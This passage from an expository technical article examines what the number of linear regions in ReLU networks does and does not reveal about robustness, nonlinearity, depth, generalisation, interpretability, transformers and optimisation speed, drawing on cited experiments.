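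Having few regions can also be a sign of failure. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that keeps it from producing the same output for every image. Within about 150 steps, only about 5% of the initial regions in the plane remained. The usual warning sign is a shrinking spread of the outputs, but the spread began to decline steadily only after about 400 steps.

### Does the drop make networks robust?

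Humayun and colleagues argue that grokking, including the late gain in robustness, happens because the regions around the data grow and the boundaries move to the class border. In their experiments, the late drop in region density always began before the gain in robustness, which is consistent with this explanation. But some other change could produce the same order by first lowering the density and then, as it continued, making the network robust.

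Large regions don't guarantee robustness. A linear classifier has a single region but can still be fragile. Suppose it multiplies each of 784 pixels by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the output by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 2.35, which reverses any decision with a smaller margin. Robustness depends on how steep the function is compared with this margin. In the convolutional network with batch normalisation, the density fell late in training without a gain in robustness, although the fall was smaller and started from a higher level.

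Smaller gradients and lower feature rank are plausible causes of both the fall in local complexity and the rise in robustness. Local complexity is a weighted sum of the neurons' gradients, so changes that shrink these gradients will often lower it. Lower rank means the features respond in fewer directions, which leaves an attacker fewer to use. On MNIST, the rank fell at about the same time as local complexity, while robustness rose.

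Total variation measures the average output gradient without accounting for the margin, so its spike under ordinary initialisation may not count against this explanation, even though the network became more robust at the same time. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes the output ten times as steep without changing any classification or making the network easier to fool. Dividing each gradient by the margin at that point would give a fairer test.

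The PGD attack relies on gradients, and Patel and Montúfar note that small gradients make it less effective, so an apparent gain in robustness could partly be a failure of the attack. Humayun and colleagues also tested a grokking network with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The network's robustness to AutoAttack rose as well, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

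Changing the regions directly would be more informative than watching them change. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) did this in *Provable Robustness of ReLU Networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, using a training objective that favors large regions around the data. Their method made networks more robust, but it also pushed the decision boundary away from the data, which improves robustness by itself. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to move the region boundaries while keeping the margins and gradients the same.

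## What the region count says about the learned function

Random and trained networks have few regions compared with the maximum, but the number can still be enormous. This weakens the inference, made by some researchers, that these networks compute simple functions. A network with 784 inputs and one layer of 10,000 neurons has about 10¹¹⁹² regions for generic weights. That is a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000 (about 10³⁰¹⁰) conceivable activation patterns, but the MNIST training set has only 60,000 images. In any dataset that anyone could collect, every image could have its own region, so a count of this size doesn't prevent the network from memorising its data.

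With fewer neurons, the count is a sizable fraction of the maximum. For a one-layer network with d inputs and 2d + 1 neurons, the shallow count is exactly half of all conceivable patterns. With 784 inputs, this happens at 1,569 neurons.

Real inputs also spread over many regions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a small two-layer transformer whose ReLU layers have 256 neurons each. Across 220,738 samples, the first ReLU layer produced 67,313 different patterns and the second produced 145,834, an average of about 3.3 and 1.5 samples per pattern.

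### Regions that hardly differ

The region count also doesn't measure how much the function's slope changes from one region to the next. The sawtooth with four teeth from the section on folding goes up and down between 0 and 1 in eight linear pieces. Adding 1/800 of this sawtooth to the straight line y = x gives a second function with kinks in the same seven places, so it also has eight pieces. But its slopes alternate between 1.01 and 0.99, and its graph would look like a straight line. The sawtooth rises and falls by a total of 8, while the second function only rises from 0 to 1.

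Neighbouring regions in wide networks often have nearly the same gradient, because crossing a boundary switches only one neuron. In a random one-layer network with 10,000 neurons, about 5,000 are on at any input. Their contributions to the gradient are independent, so they partly cancel, and their sum is about √5,000 ≈ 71 times as large as a typical single contribution. Crossing one boundary therefore changes the gradient by roughly 1.4%.

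Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether the number of regions reflects how nonlinear a trained network is. Their measure of nonlinearity, absolute deviation, compares the network's output along a line segment with a straight line between the outputs at the two ends. It is the area between the two graphs:

∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

where f is the network's output and a is the straight line. For the sawtooth above, this area is 0.5. For the second function, it is 0.000625.

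The experiments used two image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each of 1,024 training images gave one closed path, made by joining shifted copies of the image so that the path stayed close to realistic images. Along each path, an algorithm repeatedly found the next region boundary and moved just past it, which gave both the number of regions and the absolute deviation.

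A network that memorises random labels has to compute a more nonlinear function, and one trained on altered copies of its images (data augmentation) should compute a smoother one. The table shows how often each measure was higher in the network that should be more nonlinear, as a share of the paths on CIFAR-10:

| More nonlinear vs less nonlinear | VGG8: deviation | VGG8: regions | ResNet18: deviation | ResNet18: regions |
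|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random labels vs none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% random labels vs none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation vs augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |

When VGG8 memorised random labels, practically every path crossed fewer regions, although the function had become more nonlinear. Within a single network, paths that crossed more regions didn't reliably have a higher deviation either. The rank correlation between region count and deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

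In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. Test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit all its training labels, then fell again as the network became wider. Absolute deviation followed the same curve, but the number of regions kept rising. They conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike in very wide networks, making many of them redundant.

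Absolute deviation, like total variation, grows with the scale of the output, so part of the difference between two networks could come from larger outputs. The correlations within a single network don't have this problem, and they also show that the region count is a poor measure of nonlinearity.

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, propose another alternative, which weights each pattern by how often the data use it. They measure the entropy of a layer's activation patterns,

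−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of inputs with a given pattern. Four equally common patterns have an entropy of 2 bits. If one pattern covers 97% of the inputs and the other three cover 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. This gives little weight to regions that the data rarely visit, but it still ignores how much the function changes between them. For evenly spread inputs, the two eight-piece functions above both have an entropy of 3 bits.

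### Is depth more useful for optimisation?

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may matter more for optimisation (how easily training finds good weights) than for expressivity (which functions a network can represent). The best support is that deep and shallow networks had about the same number of regions on average, and that memorising random labels raised the counts only modestly. Ba and Caruana's shallow networks also performed nearly as well as deep ones when trained to imitate them, which suggests that the shallow networks had enough capacity and mainly lacked a good training method.

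Deep and shallow networks with equal counts can compute very different functions. The function ReLU(1 − |x| − |y|) is a pyramid that has height 1 at the origin, falls to 0 at the edges of a diamond, and stays 0 outside it. A network with four neurons in its first layer and one in its second can compute it with 8 activation regions. A one-layer network with five neurons has 16 regions for generic weights, but no one-layer network of any width can compute the pyramid exactly.

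Each neuron in a one-layer network creases the function along an entire straight line, and the slope changes by the same amount everywhere on that line. If the function is flat far from the origin, the change is zero there and therefore along the whole line. So a one-layer network that is flat outside some bounded area has no creases. A wide one-layer network can still approximate the pyramid within a bounded area, but it needs more neurons to do this accurately.

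Depth can therefore add useful functions without adding regions. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments show that one measure of expressivity hardly depends on depth in practice, but Hanin and Rolnick limit their claim about learned functions to "certain measures of complexity". We can't conclude from region counts alone that the remaining benefit of depth comes from optimisation.

### Do few regions explain generalisation?

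Large networks often have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they do well on new data. Fan and colleagues see the low number of regions as some evidence that deep networks don't overfit, because they tend to learn simple solutions. They see the low number of facets as further evidence of simplicity.

This argument works best for networks with one input. A classifier with ten linear pieces can change its answer at most ten times along the line, so it can't memorise thousands of random labels. Safran and colleagues' theorem shows that training on points along a line whose labels change only a few times can lead to a function with few pieces. For networks with more inputs, *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) cites Serra and colleagues' experiments as evidence that the number of regions is related to accuracy among similar networks.

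The random-label experiments are the strongest evidence against the general claim. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, networks that memorised random labels had only slightly more regions than networks trained on correct labels. Memorising random labels doesn't help a network classify new images, so networks with nearly the same count can generalise very differently. In Gamba and colleagues' experiments, VGG8 even had fewer regions near the data when it memorised random labels. The widest ResNet18s had the most regions while their test error was falling.

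Gamba and colleagues also compared all their networks and found that those with the same density of regions could have very different test errors. Absolute deviation predicted the error better. Similarly, Novak and colleagues found in 2018 that generalisation was related to a network's sensitivity to small input changes, but only weakly to the density of regions.

Facet counts don't support the argument either, because the upper limit of 2d on the average number of facets per region, where it holds, doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

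### Do few regions mean low frequencies?

Fourier analysis describes a function as a sum of waves, from low-frequency waves that change slowly with the input to high-frequency waves that change quickly. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ReLU networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, a tendency called spectral bias. During training, they usually fit the low-frequency parts of a target first. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers have proposed spectral bias as an explanation for why networks learn smooth functions without an explicit penalty on complexity.

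Fan and colleagues connect this bias to the regions. They argue that a network with few, simple regions doesn't oscillate much in all directions, which roughly corresponds to a low-frequency solution. There is a mathematical basis for this. For a piecewise linear function with one input that is zero outside some interval, the strength of the wave with angular frequency k is at most

(sum of the absolute changes in slope at all kinks) / k²

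If the changes in slope are limited, a function with fewer kinks must have weaker high-frequency components. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes how the frequency components of ReLU networks weaken polynomially as frequency increases.

However, the sum depends on the size of the changes as well as their number. The slope changes by 16 at each kink in the four-tooth sawtooth, but by 0.02 in its nearly straight counterpart. Few kinks can also produce high frequencies. A spike with height 1 and width 0.01 needs only three kinks but contains strong waves with dozens of cycles per unit of input. Conversely, a thousand short pieces can follow a smooth parabola, which has mostly low frequencies.

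The region count can't explain why training fits low frequencies first, because in a one-layer network with generic weights the count stays the same throughout training while the frequencies in the output change. An explanation has to include the function's slopes on the regions and how training changes them.

### The polytope lens

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do. The simplest approach is to assign a meaning to each neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons that represent a single concept.

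In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out that the meaning of a direction in activation space can depend on the size of the activations. They scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar. The direction stayed the same, but at some point the network classified the picture as a cheetah. They attribute such changes to neurons in later layers switching on or off. No neuron switches within a single polytope, so they expect directions to keep their meaning there. The classification can still change inside a polytope, because the linear function includes a constant that doesn't grow with the activations. They therefore propose groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units of description, and test three predictions.

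The first prediction was that small groups of polytopes would each have a single meaning. Black and colleagues recorded the activation patterns of many inputs in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, then clustered similar patterns. Although the patterns only record which neurons are on, most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as "http" and "https", or different words for groups of patients in medical trials. But most directions found by a standard method in the same layer of GPT-2 also had a single meaning, so this experiment doesn't show that polytopes are better units than directions.

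The second prediction was that more boundaries would separate images of different classes than images of the same class. The density of boundaries between two images was the number of neurons whose states differed, divided by the distance between the images' activations. In the trained network, this density was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in later layers but did not appear in an untrained network.

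The third prediction, that the classification would change where the boundaries were dense, was only partly correct. When Black and colleagues scaled the activations down, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. But when they scaled them up, the classification often changed in places with few boundaries. A few boundaries can be enough if the activations are large, so this is another case where a count doesn't measure how much the function changes.

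In practice, there are too many polytopes to list. One InceptionV1 layer in these experiments has a 40,768-dimensional input space. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) still relies on two-dimensional SplineCam slices to show a network's regions.

Black and colleagues deal with this by clustering the patterns, but each input then belongs to only one cluster. If 20 features can be present or absent independently, 20 directions can describe every combination, while giving each combination its own cluster would require 2²⁰ clusters, or about a million. They say they don't yet know how to break a polytope description into parts that people can understand separately, and they suggest combining polytopes with directions.

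### What carries over to transformers

Attention layers in transformers don't divide their input space into linear regions, because they combine information from different tokens, such as pieces of words, using weights that change smoothly. A layer compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to compute scores. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the layer outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values. Many transformers also use GELU instead of ReLU, so the function is curved even within one activation pattern.

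Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, study a limiting case in which each query gives all its weight to the key with the highest score. If the keys are fixed, the space of possible queries splits into convex polytopes, one for each key that can win. For several layers, they prove that the maximum number of regions grows like

T^(min(H, m − 1) × L)

where T is the number of tokens, H is the number of attention heads in each layer, m is the size of a token's vector and L is the number of layers. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel.) The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives T¹⁴⁴. Doubling the number of tokens would multiply this maximum by about 2 × 10⁴³.

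Ordinary attention resembles the limiting case only when one key scores much higher than the rest. If its score exceeds every other score by at least g, the other keys together receive at most (T − 1)e^(−g/τ) of the weight, where T is the number of tokens and τ is the softmax temperature. With 1,000 tokens and a gap of 10τ, this is about 5%. With a gap of 5τ, the formula gives no useful limit. Su and Liu prove that the approximation improves exponentially with distance from the boundaries, but many attention heads spread their weight over several tokens.

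*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) also proves that the number of linear regions transformers can attain grows exponentially with depth. Both results concern the maximum, like the first results for ReLU networks. The 2019 theorem about the average doesn't apply to them, because it assumes a piecewise linear network without shared weights, and transformers use the same weights for every token.

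The exact theory still applies to a single ReLU layer inside a transformer if we treat the layer's inputs as the input space. The two layers in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* are examples.

### Fewer regions for optimisation

The number of regions can matter in practice even when we can learn little about the function from it. Engineers often train a network to imitate a slow simulation, then search for the inputs that give the best output. A solver can do this search exactly with a mixed-integer program like the one Serra and colleagues used to count regions, which has an on/off variable for each neuron. The solver tries combinations of these variables and discards groups that can't contain the best solution. Each region corresponds to one possible combination, so fewer regions should mean less work for the solver.

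Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, developed a method that removes regions after training. It has three steps, which use a large sample of inputs:

1. Find neurons that are off for at least 90% of the inputs. If a small enough change to a neuron's bias would switch it off for the whole sample, make the change and delete the neuron.
2. Merge neurons in the same layer whose outputs are almost proportional and whose states nearly always agree.
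3. Find neurons that are on for at least 90% of the inputs, and change their biases in the same way so that they stay on.

The first two steps also adjust the next layer to compensate for the average error. On a small random network with two hidden layers, the steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44, with little change in the output.

Plate and colleagues first tested the method on the peaks function, a standard test surface with two inputs and several hills and valleys. They trained networks with five layers of 25 neurons, some with a penalty on large weights. The solver needs limits on each neuron's pre-activation, and they tried both its default limits and tighter ones that they calculated in advance. The table gives averages over five networks:

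| Network | Regions | Solving time, default limits | Solving time, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 147 s | 49 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 49 s | 20 s |
| Original, weight penalty | 8,560 | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| Region-reduced, weight penalty | 7,045 | 10 s | 1.6 s |

The region count for a one-layer network with 125 neurons is 7,876, so the count for these trained networks also stays close to the one-layer value.

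Removing 16% of the regions took less than three seconds and cut the solving time by two thirds, but it raised the average prediction error from 0.023 to 0.101. Tighter limits alone saved just as much time without removing any regions. The networks trained with a weight penalty had more regions than the others, yet were about 14 times as fast to solve. The number of regions is therefore only one influence on the difficulty, and not the strongest here. The method also deletes neurons, which reduces the number of on/off variables, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer regions.

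The benefit was greater for some larger networks. One set, with eight layers of 30 neurons and trained without a weight penalty, predicted the products of turning biomass into gas. The solver couldn't finish any of the five original networks within two hours, but it solved all five reduced versions in about two and a half minutes on average, including the time for the reduction. With a weight penalty, however, the solver needed only 19 seconds for the original networks. Plate and colleagues don't give region counts for these networks.

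The largest test was a model for producing sustainable aviation fuel at the lowest cost, with three networks and thousands of other variables, solved for 14 scenarios. Region reduction with a weight penalty typically cut the solving time by about 40% for networks with one hidden layer and 50% for networks with two. The resulting costs were mostly within 1% of the reference solution.

Two cases with reduced networks had no valid solution. Plate and colleagues think the cause was a network that predicts the shares of different hydrocarbons in the fuel. The model requires these shares to add up to one, and even slight overestimates can make this total impossible to meet.
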